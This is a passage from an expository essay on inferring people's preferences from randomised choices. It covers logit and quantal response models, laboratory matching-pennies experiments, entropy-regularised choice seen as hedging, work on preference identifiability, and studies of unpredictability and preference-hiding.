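again up to a constant. Stricter play, meaning a smaller α, requires more data. In a game with two actions, a player who takes the worse action with probability x loses only x times the gap between them, so the gap can be as large as α/x. If α is 0.01, an action that Row takes 1 percent of the time can be a full unit worse than the alternative. At half a percent it can be two units worse, the whole width of the scale. Over a thousand rounds, that is the difference between seeing the action ten times and seeing it five times.

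The same problem arises in the matching-pennies game if Row's prize rises from 320 to 4,000. Column then plays Left one time in a hundred, and the true ratio of Row's gains is 99. In 400 rounds the observer expects to see Left four times but could easily see it twice or six times. He would estimate the ratio at 199 if he saw it twice and at about 66 if he saw it six times.

### A preference that Column doesn't have

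Suppose the observer ignores the game and applies the Boltzmann model to each player separately. Column plays Right seven times as often as Left. The natural logarithm of 7 is about 1.95, so he concludes that Column values Right 1.95/β points more than Left. If β is 0.05 per point, the difference is 39 points.

Column does not prefer Right. Column's payoffs are symmetric, and both actions earn the same on average against the real Row. The seven-to-one odds in favor of Right come from Row's payoffs. If an observer watched the game with larger and larger prizes for Row, Column's taste for Right would seem to grow, even though Column never receives the prize.

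| Row's prize | Column's use of Left | Ratio of Row's gains | Apparent advantage of Right to Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 320 | 12.5% | 7 | 1.95/β |
| 1,000 | 4% | 24 | 3.18/β |
| 4,000 | 1% | 99 | 4.60/β |

Row splits evenly whatever the prize, so the observer concludes that Top and Bottom are worth the same to him. That is correct on average, since each earns 75 when the prize is 320. But the observer would not know that Row gains 280 points from the right choice whenever Column plays Left.

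Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) does account for the opponent, so one might expect it to do better. In its logit form, a player's log odds equal λ times the difference in average payoffs, with the averages taken over what the opponent actually does. For Row the log odds are 0, which gives

0 = λ · [(1/8) · (gain from Top against Left) − (7/8) · (gain from Bottom against Right)].

The first gain must again be seven times the second, whatever λ is, as long as it isn't zero. QRE recovers Row's payoffs as well as exact equilibrium does, because a player with even odds is indifferent under both models. For Column the equation is

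ln 7 = λ · [(1/2) · (gain from Right against Top) − (1/2) · (gain from Left against Bottom)].

The observer now concludes that Column's first gain exceeds the second by 2 · ln 7/λ, or 3.89/λ, when both are really 40. At λ = 0.1 per point, he would be wrong by about 39 points. Considering the opponent's behavior hasn't helped, because the observer still treats uneven odds as evidence of uneven payoffs. The error shrinks as λ grows, so he can make it small by assuming that the players are nearly perfect, but that is nearly the same as assuming exact equilibrium.

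An experimenter who knows the payoff table could in principle catch the mistake. If Row plays Top exactly half the time, Column's two actions earn the same and logit QRE predicts an even split. But in practice the two models are hard to tell apart when noise is low. With λ at 1 per point, logit QRE predicts that Row plays Top 52.4 percent of the time and Column plays Left 12.5 percent of the time. Row's slight lean toward Top makes Right worth 1.95 points more to Column, which is enough for Column to play Right seven times as often as Left. It would take about 1,700 rounds to distinguish 52.4 percent from 50 percent with reasonable confidence.

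### When the shape of the errors is unknown

The figure of ln 7 also depends on the logit formula, which assumes a particular distribution of errors. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that if the error distribution is left open, QRE can fit any choice frequencies that give each action some positive probability. This is the source of the objection mentioned in the first section, that QRE can fit any behavior. The result holds even if the errors attached to different actions are required to be independent or to have the same distribution, but not both.

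Column's behavior illustrates the proof. Suppose Right has no error, while Left has an error of +7 points with probability one eighth and −1 point with probability seven eighths, which averages zero. Left and Right both earn 60, so Column picks Left exactly when the error on Left is positive, or one eighth of the time. QRE then fits the data perfectly with Column's true payoffs.

It fits false payoffs just as well. If Left were really worth 10 points *more* than Right, an error of −11 with probability seven eighths and +77 with probability one eighth would also average zero and make Column pick Left one eighth of the time. Haile and colleagues conclude that the choice frequencies from a single game contain no information about unknown payoffs unless the observer restricts the errors further. The same is true for one person choosing alone. They add that this matters little to experimenters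 who set the payoffs themselves. But an observer trying to infer preferences doesn't know the payoffs.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded by restricting behavior directly. They mainly require that a player takes better actions more often, and takes an action more often when its payoff rises and the others stay the same. Behavior must also change smoothly with payoffs, so two equally good actions must be equally frequent. The experimenter with the payoff table would see that Column breaks this rule. The observer without the table would still wrongly conclude that Right earns Column more than Left, but would no longer estimate how much more.

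Another way to restrict the errors is to compare several games and assume that their distribution stays the same. Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that this is enough to recover both the error distribution and the player's utility for money, without assuming a formula for either. Their method relies on the fact that a player's average payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities. If F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between Column's two errors, then

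F⁻¹(probability that Column plays Left) = c₀ + c₁ · (probability that Row plays Top),

where c₀ and c₁ depend only on Column's own payoffs. The experimenter holds those payoffs fixed and varies Row's. As Row's behavior changes, Column's responses trace out F.

The equation also gives a test for exact equilibrium. It implies that while Column's payoffs stay fixed, Column's frequencies can change only if Row's do. But in exact equilibrium, raising Row's prize changes Column's frequencies and not Row's. No single error distribution can produce equilibrium play both before and after the prize rises, so the test requires comparing two games.

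Hoelzemann and colleagues ran their test on people playing matching pennies. It rejected QRE for about 70 percent of participants under the usual assumptions of logit errors and risk neutrality, but for about 30 percent when it allowed flexible errors and utility. Participants also leaned toward whichever action was at the top of the screen. An analyst who assumed that errors average zero would have counted that lean as part of the payoffs. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) reports a similar pattern with a different test that takes the payoffs as known. That test rejects QRE on the pooled data but fails to reject it for more than half of the individual players.

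Outside the laboratory, an analyst usually can't vary the opponent's payoffs. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider firms that compete over time, where each firm's choices depend on its current profit, its future position and what its rival is likely to do. Even in a small game with two states and two actions for each firm, an analyst who puts no restrictions on the payoffs needs to see at least three different rival strategies and two different sets of rules for how today's actions affect tomorrow's state to infer them.

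Those counts show only whether a solution exists. Rival entry rates of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 are three different strategies, but an analyst would need an enormous sample to learn anything from the differences. Liu and Lin show that if the strategies are ten times closer together, the analyst needs about a hundred times as much data, or about ten thousand times as much if the payoff depends on two rivals jointly. They examined 2,204 quarterly observations of US airline routes, in which Southwest was active 95.4 percent of the time. The best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behavior covered a range of only 8.9.

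### Softmax as a hedge

So far the observer has made mistakes because a real opponent was present. The Boltzmann formula is also ambiguous when a person chooses alone, because it describes both a person who makes errors and a person who deliberately hedges against an imaginary opponent.

Suppose a person chooses option a with probability p(a), and an adversary then lowers the value of each option by an amount d(a). A negative d(a) raises the value. The adversary knows the probabilities but not which option she will pick, and must keep within a budget:

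Σ exp(β · d(a)) ≤ 1.

To hurt her as much as possible, the adversary makes the average reduction Σ p(a) · d(a) as large as the budget allows. Let x(a) = exp(β · d(a)). These are positive numbers that add up to at most 1, and the adversary wants to maximize (1/β) Σ p(a) · ln x(a). A standard inequality says that the best choice is x(a) = p(a), which means d(a) = (1/β) · ln p(a). The person is left with

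Σ p(a) · v(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) · ln p(a).

This is the average value plus an entropy bonus, the sum that the Boltzmann probabilities maximize. So a person who wants the best guaranteed result against this adversary will choose exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts.

After the adversary has acted, option a is worth v(a) − (1/β) · ln p(a). Under the Boltzmann probabilities, this equals (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β · v(b)) for every option, so she is indifferent between them, like Row and Column in equilibrium. For example, if two options have values of 1 and 0 and β = 1, she picks the better one with probability 0.731. The better option is then worth 1 + 0.313 and the other 0 + 1.313, so both are worth 1.313.

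This adversary is strange because it has raised both values. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, attribute this to how the budget is written. If the *average* of exp(β · d(a)) over the options must be at most 1, the adversary can lower some values if it raises others. The person's best probabilities stay the same, but the adversary now cuts the better option from 1 to 0.620 and raises the worse one from 0 to 0.620. Mixing with these probabilities guarantees her an average of 0.620, while always taking the better option would guarantee only 0.307 and an even split 0.5.

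On this account, a lower β means the values might be further from what she thinks they are. Halving β doubles every change the adversary can make. A person with a low β, who would be considered unreliable on the usual interpretation, may be choosing carefully among options whose values she doesn't trust. The inferred gap in value is ln(odds)/β on both accounts, but they differ on whether she would be better off if somebody made her choices more consistent.

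Researchers found this link while asking why artificial agents do well when their designers add an entropy bonus to the reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) proved that maximizing reward plus entropy is equivalent to a game against an opponent who chooses the reward function. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extended the result to a broad class of penalties. Any behavior optimal under one of these penalties is also optimal for an ordinary reward maximizer facing a worst-case reward.

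That class includes the convex costs in Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki's model, where choosers like spreading out their choices for its own sake. So a chooser who likes variety and one who distrusts her own valuations can behave identically, and both can look like someone making errors. Neither violates Regularity when her choices follow the Boltzmann formula.

Raiffa's chooser, who bets on red and black, is hedging too, but she violates Regularity because her adversary fills the urn. Any change to the urn that hurts the bet on red helps the bet on black, so the two bets protect each other. The adversary behind the Boltzmann formula treats all the options alike, and no two of them protect each other in this way. An observer can therefore detect hedging like hers by changing the menu, but not hedging against the Boltzmann adversary.

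Eysenbach and Levine also give the formula an interpretation that requires neither errors nor an adversary. Suppose a searcher is looking for a cookie in one of two jars. She can't remember where she has looked, so she must use the same probabilities on every attempt. She thinks the cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8. If she always looks left, she may never find it. To minimize the expected number of attempts, she should choose each jar in proportion to the square root of the probability that it holds the cookie, which means looking left two thirds of the time. She then needs 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 2 if she matches her beliefs and looks left 80 percent of the time. An observer who applied the Boltzmann model would conclude that she values the left jar (ln 2)/β more than the right, but she has no preference between the jars, and her odds reflect only her beliefs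 about where the cookie is.

### Preferences cannot be read from behavior alone

Many explanations fit the same frequencies, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the observer can't find the right one by choosing the simplest. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behavior and must infer both parts.

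Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits the observed behavior, because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce that behavior regardless. Whatever an assistant does to help without such assumptions, some reward function that fits the data makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

More data doesn't solve the problem, because a planner can specify what the person does in every situation. Hoelzemann and colleagues' method can use comparisons between games only because they already assume, about the planner, that players maximize expected utility apart from errors, know each other's probabilities, and make the same kind of errors in every game.

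Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum. Applied to the tennis player from the first section, they would be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces this sequence of serves.
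- She wants to make exactly this sequence of serves, and she succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly this sequence, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.

Their formal setting covers deterministic behavior, including pseudo-random behavior such as serving by the second hand of a watch. They also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite explanation of similar complexity. If "she wants to win and plays well" fits the data, so does "she wants to lose and plays as badly as possible for someone with that aim". In the matching-pennies game, the observer couldn't determine the sign of Row's payoffs even when he assumed Row was rational. Once he allows for irrationality, he has the same problem with every kind of behavior.

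The proof shows that the absurd explanations are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible one is more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. A realistic account of a person's planner would have to include, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what she will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so the observed behavior can't settle every detail. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

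They think the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably, which he can't derive from behavior. People make these assumptions all the time when they judge each other, and often agree. The inferences earlier in this section rely on them too. An observer who uses the indifference equations assumes that players respond optimally to each other, and one who uses logit QRE assumes that they make errors that follow a certain pattern.

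Evidence about how a person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were even stronger, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If the observer could inspect her reasoning, he would see whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's behavior, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. Even then, he would need to know which parts of her reasoning represent the cards and which represent Bob.

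If the observer assumes that the tennis player would rather win points than lose them and that both players respond well to each other, he can rule out the mirror-image preferences. Because the returner guesses left and right equally often, he can also infer that serving away from the returner's guess gains her as much when the guess is left as when it is right. To learn how much she wants to win, he would have to see her give up something else for a point, such as effort or money.

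## Laboratory games: how people mix against an opponent or an onlooker

The observer in the last section had to infer the matching-pennies payoffs from the players' choices alone. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so anyone can check such an inference against them. The game with the prize of 320 comes from Goeree and Holt (2001), *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. University of Virginia undergraduates, randomly matched in 25 pairs, each played it once for a cent a point.

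They ran three versions, which differ only in what Row gets for the combination of Top and Left.

| Row's prize | Top, observed | Top, equilibrium | Left, observed | Left, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 320 | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 44 | 8% | 50% | 80% | 90.9% |

With a prize of 80, the 25 players in each role split 13 to 12 between their two actions. With a prize of 320, 24 of the 25 Row players chose Top, and with a prize of 44 only two did. This is the own-payoff effect that exact equilibrium rules out. The Column players seem to have expected it, since most of them chose the action that does well against the Row players' choices. Goeree and Holt conclude that the equilibrium prediction "seems to work only by coincidence" when the payoffs are symmetric.

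### Checking the inferences

Suppose an observer sees the choice frequencies for the 320 game and assumes exact equilibrium. He infers Row's payoffs from Column's choices, which were 84% Right and 16% Left, and concludes that Row gains 5.25 times as much from the better choice against Left as from the better choice against Right. The true ratio is 7, so his estimate is fairly close.

He infers Column's payoffs from Row's choices and gets them badly wrong. Because Row played Top 24 times as often as Bottom, he concludes that Column gains 24 times as much from answering Bottom correctly as from answering Top correctly. But Column gains 40 points either way. When the prize falls to 44, he concludes the opposite, that answering Top correctly is worth 11.5 times as much, although Column's payoffs haven't changed.

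Applied to each role separately, the Boltzmann model correctly infers which action paid more, because both groups usually took it. Against the Column players they actually faced, Row players averaged 84.8 points from Top and 73.6 from Bottom. Column players averaged 78.4 from Right and 41.6 from Left, because Row nearly always played Top. But Row players chose the better action more consistently than Column players did, even though they gained less from it. Dividing the log odds of each group's choices by the true gap in points gives a β of 0.28 per point for Row and 0.045 for Column. If the observer had estimated β from Column and then used it on Row, he would have put the gap between Top and Bottom at about 70 points instead of 11.

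These percentages describe groups of 25 people who each chose once, so they don't show how any one person mixes. Each person would have to play the game repeatedly to show that.

### Why a player's own prize matters

Own-payoff effects persist with repetition, though they shrink. In a 1995 experiment by the economist Jack Ochs, groups of sixteen people played similar games for 56 to 64 rounds with changing partners. Row's prize was 1, 4 or 9, and every other winning payoff was 1. Row should have played Top half the time in all three games, but played it more often when the prize was larger.

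Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) predicts this. A larger prize raises what Top earns on average, so a noisy Row plays it more. Column then plays Right more, but a noisy Column doesn't respond sharply enough to cancel Top's advantage. But the model predicts too large an effect. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) proposes correcting this by adding risk aversion. If a payoff of x is worth x^(1 − r) to a player, with r above zero, its worth rises less than proportionally with its size. The estimate of r was 0.42 in Ochs's games, 0.44 in a new game and 0.43 in a third experiment. At 0.43, a prize four times as large is worth only 2.2 times as much.

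The new game tested this explanation. Each player had a safe action that paid 160 or 200 and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. Goeree and colleagues prove that if players care only about average money, Column picks the risky action at least half the time in every QRE, however noisy the players are. Column players picked it 35 percent of the time overall, and less than half the time in each of the six sessions. Given what Row players did, the risky action would have earned Column about 201 on average and the safe one 181, so an observer who equated value with money would have to infer a negative β for Column. The same participants had also chosen between lotteries, and the risk aversion estimated from those choices brought the predicted frequencies close to the observed ones. This is stronger support than a good fit to the game data alone, because the risk aversion was estimated from separate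 choices.

QRE with risk aversion still treats the mixing as error. In Beggs (2021), in *Games with Second-Order Expected Utility*, players mix because they want to. Suppose Row plays Top with probability p in the game with a prize of 9, and Column plays Left with probability q. Row averages 9p if Column plays Left and 1 − p if Column plays Right. Row is content to take the average over Row's own coin toss but dislikes the risk that comes from Column, and so maximizes

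q · U(9p) + (1 − q) · U(1 − p),

where U is a curve that flattens as payoffs rise. Always playing Top would leave Row with nothing whenever Column played Right, so Row puts some probability on Bottom as insurance. This is Raiffa's hedge with a live opponent in place of the urn. Row now strictly prefers one particular mixture, and that mixture depends on Row's own prize.

Beggs fitted all three models to Ochs's data. The table gives Row's use of Top, which would be 50 percent in exact equilibrium.

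| Row's prize | Observed | QRE | QRE with risk aversion | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.2% | 61.7% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| 9 | 59.5% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 61.2% |

The hedging model comes close with one adjustable number, while QRE with risk aversion needs two. In a later and larger experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, hedging fits better than either version of QRE. Hedging does much worse in twelve games that Selten and Chmura studied. In six of them, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the equilibrium mixture guarantees the same average payoff whatever the opponent does. Players then have nothing to hedge against, and the model therefore predicts that they will play the exact equilibrium, which they didn't. In the games where own-payoff effects are best known, a model in which people make errors and one in which they mix on purpose fit about equally well.

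Kindness could also produce the effect. According to *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023), the Virginia results fit a version of QRE in which players care about each other's earnings. Even without noise, if Column values each of Row's points at 14 percent of one of Column's own, Column loses little by letting Row win 320. Row then has to play Top about 96 percent of the time to keep Column indifferent, as in Virginia. But with a prize of 44, the same degree of kindness has Row playing Top 47 percent of the time, and the observed figure was 8 percent. To match that, Column would have to value Row's points at 92 percent of Column's own. Kindness alone therefore explains the two results poorly, and it needs the noise in QRE as well.

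### A group with almost no own-payoff effect

In the Chinese study, run in 2012, students at Tsinghua University in Beijing played the 320 and 44 games for 50 rounds each, with a new random partner every round. Row players chose Top 53 percent of the time with the large prize and 40 percent with the small one. Only the second figure differs significantly from half. The larger prize raised that share by 13 percentage points, compared with 88 in Virginia. Column players strayed further from equilibrium, choosing Left 27 percent of the time in the 320 game and 72 percent in the 44 game.

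The observer's errors would be reversed if he used the 320 game at Tsinghua. He would estimate the ratio of Column's payoffs at 0.89, close to the true value of 1, but the ratio of Row's gains at 2.8, far below the true value of 7.

Repetition may explain part of the difference from Virginia, but not all of it, because Row players in earlier repeated experiments still leaned toward the large prize. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* suggests that people from collectivist cultures are better at taking another person's point of view, which the equilibrium calculation requires. Nobody tested that idea in these games. A more mundane possible explanation is familiarity with game theory. Every participant had heard of it, and about a third had taken a course in it. Row players who had taken a course stayed closer to the equilibrium mix, though the evidence for this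 is weak.

To fit QRE to the Tsinghua choices, the researchers had to assume spite, meaning that players dislike each other's gains. The spite parameter was 0.2 in one game and 1.2 in the other, and they suggest that larger prizes provoke more spite. But the same people played both games in the same hour, so the sixfold difference makes the parameter look more like an adjustment to improve the fit than a measure of a trait.

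Together, the Row players chose each action about half the time. Individual players varied widely, however, so an observer who watched only one of them could have reached almost any conclusion.

### What a departure from equilibrium reveals

An observer can learn about Row's prize from Row's own choices only because real players depart from exact equilibrium. In the Virginia experiment, the observer could have ranked the three prizes correctly from how often Row played Top. This is much harder with practiced players. The observer would need about 700 rounds of each game to distinguish Ochs's 54.2 percent from his 59.5 percent with reasonable confidence.

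He would also need to know why Row departs from equilibrium. In the hedging model, the effect of the prize depends on how strongly Row dislikes the risk that comes from Column. With the degree of dislike that best fits Ochs's data, raising the prize from 1 to 9 increases Row's use of Top from 50 to 61 percent. If U is logarithmic, the prize has no effect. If U is more sharply curved, Row hedges more when the prize is larger and plays Top less often. Doubling the logarithmic case's measure of curvature lowers Row's use of Top to 29 percent. This assumes that Column has the same attitude to risk. So a Row who rarely plays Top may have a small prize, or a large prize and a strong dislike of risk.

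If kindness affects how people play, Row's frequencies partly reflect how Column feels about Row. An observer who treats them as evidence of Row's own values would mistakenly attribute Column's feelings to Row.

### How well people randomize

Even a player who uses each move with the right frequency is easy to beat if earlier moves help predict the next one. In the symmetric game, each player gets 80 points for winning a round and 40 for losing. If Row plays Top half the time but switches moves on 60 percent of rounds, a Column player who always bets on a switch wins 60 percent of rounds, and Row's average falls from 60 points to 56.

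*Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (Kikumoto and Mayr, 2019) explains that people who must choose between two tasks at random tend to repeat the task they have just done. People also tend to repeat a move that has just won and abandon one that has just lost. Both habits create serial dependence, in which a choice depends on earlier choices or their results.

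To test whether people randomize better when they have a reason to, Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu (1992) compared the sequences people produced in a competitive game with those they produced when simply told to be random. The competitive sequences came closer to true randomness. An observer who fitted the Boltzmann model would have judged the competitive players less careful, although they had more reason to take care. If the variation were only error, playing against an opponent shouldn't have made it more random. Budescu and Rapoport (1994) followed up the 1992 study with two more experiments in *Subjective randomization in one- and two-person games*.

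People don't always randomize, though, even against an opponent. Across five experiments with computer and human opponents, Kikumoto and Mayr found that players alternated between predicting the opponent and choosing more or less at random. In the basic version, two players, a fox and a rabbit, each picked one of two rules, and the fox won if they picked the same one. Each computer opponent switched rules at a fixed rate, between 20 and 80 percent of the time, but otherwise chose randomly and never reacted to the player.

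Against an opponent who usually switches, a player who has just won should switch too. A player who has just lost should repeat the same choice, because the opponent's next move will probably make it win. Against an opponent who rarely switches, both rules reverse. After wins, players followed this logic fairly well, switching more against opponents who switched more. After losses, they came closer to switching half the time, whoever they were facing. In a version with only two options, players responded to the opponent's switching rate about twice as strongly after wins as after losses (slopes of 0.41 and 0.22).

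Lengthening the pause between rounds from 0.3 seconds to one second made no difference, so players didn't lack time to think after a loss. After wins, brain activity recorded over the middle of the frontal scalp carried information about the opponent's strategy and predicted the player's next choice, but after losses it carried almost none. Choosing at random after a loss cost players money here because they could still have exploited the computer's pattern, though it might have protected them against a person who was learning their habits.

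An observer who fits a single β to the whole session would average over choices made after wins and choices made after losses. The observer can infer a good deal about the player's beliefs about the opponent from choices after wins but much less from choices after losses, although the player presumably wants to win just as much in both cases.

### Unpredictability in conflict

With only two actions, a player can do little more than vary their order and proportions. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *On Being Unpredictable and Winning*, studied a contest with eleven. An attacker and a defender each start a round with 10 units and decide at the same moment how many to spend on fighting. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker keeps his own unspent units and takes the defender's. Otherwise, each keeps their own unspent units. The attacker wants to strike when the defender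 has spent nothing, and the defender wants to spend just enough to stop him, so both have reason to be unpredictable.

In equilibrium, both players mix. The attacker spends 2.62 on average and the defender 3.38, and neither ever spends more than 6. An attacker who spends all 10 ends up with at most 10, which he could have had by spending nothing.

De Dreu and colleagues reanalyzed nine experiments from their laboratory at Leiden University, with 650 participants. Attackers spent 4.40 on average and defenders 5.24. Together they spent 46 percent of their resources on fighting, compared with 30 percent in equilibrium. In one-off encounters, spending varied from round to round about as much as it would in equilibrium, but some of the variation came from amounts that no one would spend in equilibrium. Depending on the experiment, 17 to 50 percent of attacks were above 6.

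Attackers whose spending varied more won more contests but earned less money. Unpredictability may have helped them win, but the correlation doesn't isolate its effect, because an attacker who sometimes spends 8 or 9 will both vary more and win more just by outspending the defender.

In a second study, 200 people saw five rounds of a real contest and were paid for correctly guessing what each side would spend in the sixth. They were wrong 75 percent of the time about attackers and 77 percent about defenders, and their errors were larger when earlier spending had varied more. A blind guess among the eleven possible amounts would be wrong 91 percent of the time, so the players were hard to predict but not perfectly random.

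De Dreu and colleagues think that some people attack at levels that can't pay because they want to win "no matter what". They measured testosterone, a hormone linked to competition for status, in 27 men before the contest. Men with more of it varied their attacks more and went above 6 more often, but their defending showed no such pattern. A further study of 53 pairs, most of them women, again linked testosterone to variable attacks, and linked variable attacks to greater physical arousal in the defender. The researchers measured testosterone but didn't administer it, so it may not be the cause.

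If the extreme attacks come from a strong preference for winning, an observer who assumed that attackers wanted money would mistake them for blunders and infer a low β. He would miss that preference, even though the attacks are the clearest sign of it in the players' behavior.

Unpredictable behavior may also work by unsettling people, which doesn't depend on hiding the next move. *The advantages of being unpredictable* (2013) argues that negotiators whose displayed emotions keep changing extract concessions because the other side feels less in control of the outcome.

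### Hiding a preference from an onlooker

Attackers hide what they are about to do, but people may also want to hide what they value, which doesn't require randomness. *Hiding opinions by minimizing disclosed information* (Tang, Ghorbani and Chorus, 2021) gives the example of a group of vegetarians and meat-eaters at a restaurant that serves only steak and salad. A meat-eater who would rather not reveal that he approves of eating meat can order the salad, because vegetarians and meat-eaters both eat salad but only meat-eaters order steak.

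Chorus, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2021), in *Obfuscation maximization-based decision-making*, turn this idea into a model. The onlooker starts out thinking that all the preferences a person might have are equally likely. After seeing a choice, she revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The uncertainty she has left is the entropy of her revised beliefs,

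H = −Σ P(preference | choice) · log P(preference | choice).

Someone who cares only about hiding picks the option that leaves H highest. Someone who also cares about the outcome maximizes u + γH, where u is the option's ordinary value and γ is the weight he puts on hiding.

Their main example is a politician voting on three plans for tourism in a beautiful region. The first plan scores 3 for the economy and 0 for nature, the second is a compromise that scores 1.5 on each, and the third scores 0 and 3. The politician gives each goal a weight of 0, 1 or 2, which makes nine possible sets of weights. The onlooker's uncertainty, calculated with base-10 logarithms, starts at 0.95. A vote for either extreme plan reduces it to 0.77, but a vote for the compromise reduces it only to 0.89.

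In the calculation behind those figures, the onlooker starts with an 11 percent probability that the politician cares a lot about the economy and not at all about nature. A vote for the first plan raises that probability to 26 percent, while a vote for the compromise lowers it to under 3 percent, even if he does have that preference. The compromise vote also makes her more confident that he weighs the two goals equally, which is wrong if he chose it to hide a strong preference.

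To hide his preferences, he may have to choose a plan he values less. If his weights are 2 for the economy and 1 for nature, the first plan is worth 6 to him and the compromise 4.5. He will give up those 1.5 units only if γ is above about 13. If he cares equally about both goals, all three plans are worth the same to him, so he loses nothing by hiding.

Chorus and colleagues distinguish hiding from deceiving. A deceiver wants the onlooker to reach a particular false conclusion, while a hider wants her to reach none. Their game rewards only hiding. One player secretly receives one of five rules, each of which permits some of five options and forbids the others. He picks an option that his rule permits. The onlooker sees all five rules and his choice, then either guesses which rule he has or declines to guess. She earns 10 euros for a correct guess, nothing for a wrong one and 5 for declining.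 He earns 10 euros if she declines and nothing if she guesses, even if she is wrong.

In one of the ten tasks, the hider's rule permits options 2, 3 and 4, and a good hider would choose option 2. Three rules permit option 2, and each of them permits three options in all. Three rules also permit option 4, but one of them permits nothing else. If the onlooker assumes that people choose at random among the options their rule permits, the three rules are equally likely after option 2. A guess would then earn her 3.33 euros on average, so she should decline to guess. After option 4, the rule that permits nothing else has a probability of 60 percent, and guessing it would earn her 6 euros on average. Option 3 is even worse for the hider, because it makes one rule 75 percent likely. After option 3 or 4, the onlooker's best guess would be wrong, but the hider would still lose his 10 euros.

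Sixty-two students at Delft University of Technology played in pairs and made 310 choices as the hider. They picked the option that left the most uncertainty 59 percent of the time and the most revealing one 9 percent of the time; random choice would give 33 percent for each. Onlookers guessed only 51 times and were right 19 times, so they earned an average of 3.73 euros per guess, less than the 5 euros they could have taken instead.

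The students could have chosen without calculating any entropies, by counting how many rules permit each option and picking the option with the most. In 90 percent of cases, the option they chose came first or tied for first on that count. The count usually leaves a tie, as it does between options 2 and 4 above. A second heuristic breaks the tie by taking the rules that permit each tied option and adding up how many options those rules permit, which gives 9 for option 2 and 7 for option 4. When there was a tie, students picked the option this heuristic favors 62 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. The count therefore explains most of their choices, and the second heuristic adds only a little. The entropy model fits the choices slightly better than the count does.

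Unlike the tennis player, the politician and the diner don't appear to choose at random. The politician votes for the compromise every time, so an observer who has learned to be careful with evenly split choices would see no reason for caution.

### Small stakes, novices and induced payoffs

An experimenter controls what players earn but not everything they want. Column players in the safe-or-risky game turned down the action with the higher average payoff, and some attackers apparently gave up money for the satisfaction of winning. Experimenters can therefore check an inference only against the monetary payoffs they set. When the inferred payoffs differ from those, the method may have failed, or it may have detected a preference for something other than money.

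Assigned payoffs also limit what the hiding game can show. The players were given their rule on a card and had no reason to be embarrassed by it. They had also just been studying statistical models of choice, and the experimenters had adjusted the payments in pilot sessions until hiding was clearly the best policy. Chorus and colleagues say the game tests whether people can hide a motive when paid to, not whether they do so in ordinary life.

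The stakes were small. A Row player in Virginia who chose Bottom instead of Top in the 320 game gave up 11 cents on average. When McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber multiplied all the payoffs in one of their games by four, Row's use of the high-prize action fell only from 64 to 59 percent. According to Beggs, QRE with a fixed λ predicts a much larger fall, from 72 to 56 percent. An observer who applied one value of β to both the low-payoff and high-payoff games would therefore underestimate how much more was at stake in the second. But even the quadrupled stakes were very small, so the result doesn't show how people mix when a salary or a championship depends on it.

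Most of the players were also new to the game. In one of the Tsinghua sessions, Column players moved toward the equilibrium mix by about one percentage point every four rounds. Their average over the 50 rounds was still well short of it, so the experiment may have ended before they had finished learning.

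## Field data: how professional athletes mix

Professional athletes spend years learning to be unpredictable, and a title can depend on how well they do it. Sport is therefore a useful check on the laboratory games, where most players were novices and the stakes were small. Athletes' goals are also well known. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, assume that a tennis player cares only about winning the point, but an analyst couldn't assume nearly as much about people choosing jobs or restaurants.

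### The equal-win-rate test

Walker and Wooders treat each point as a small game in which the server aims left or right while the returner guesses which. They illustrate it with invented chances that the server wins the point:

| | Returner expects left | Returner expects right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Serve right** | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the returner guesses left two thirds of the time, so the server wins 65 percent of points whether the serve goes left or right. The server goes left 8 times in 15, which makes both guesses equally good for the returner.

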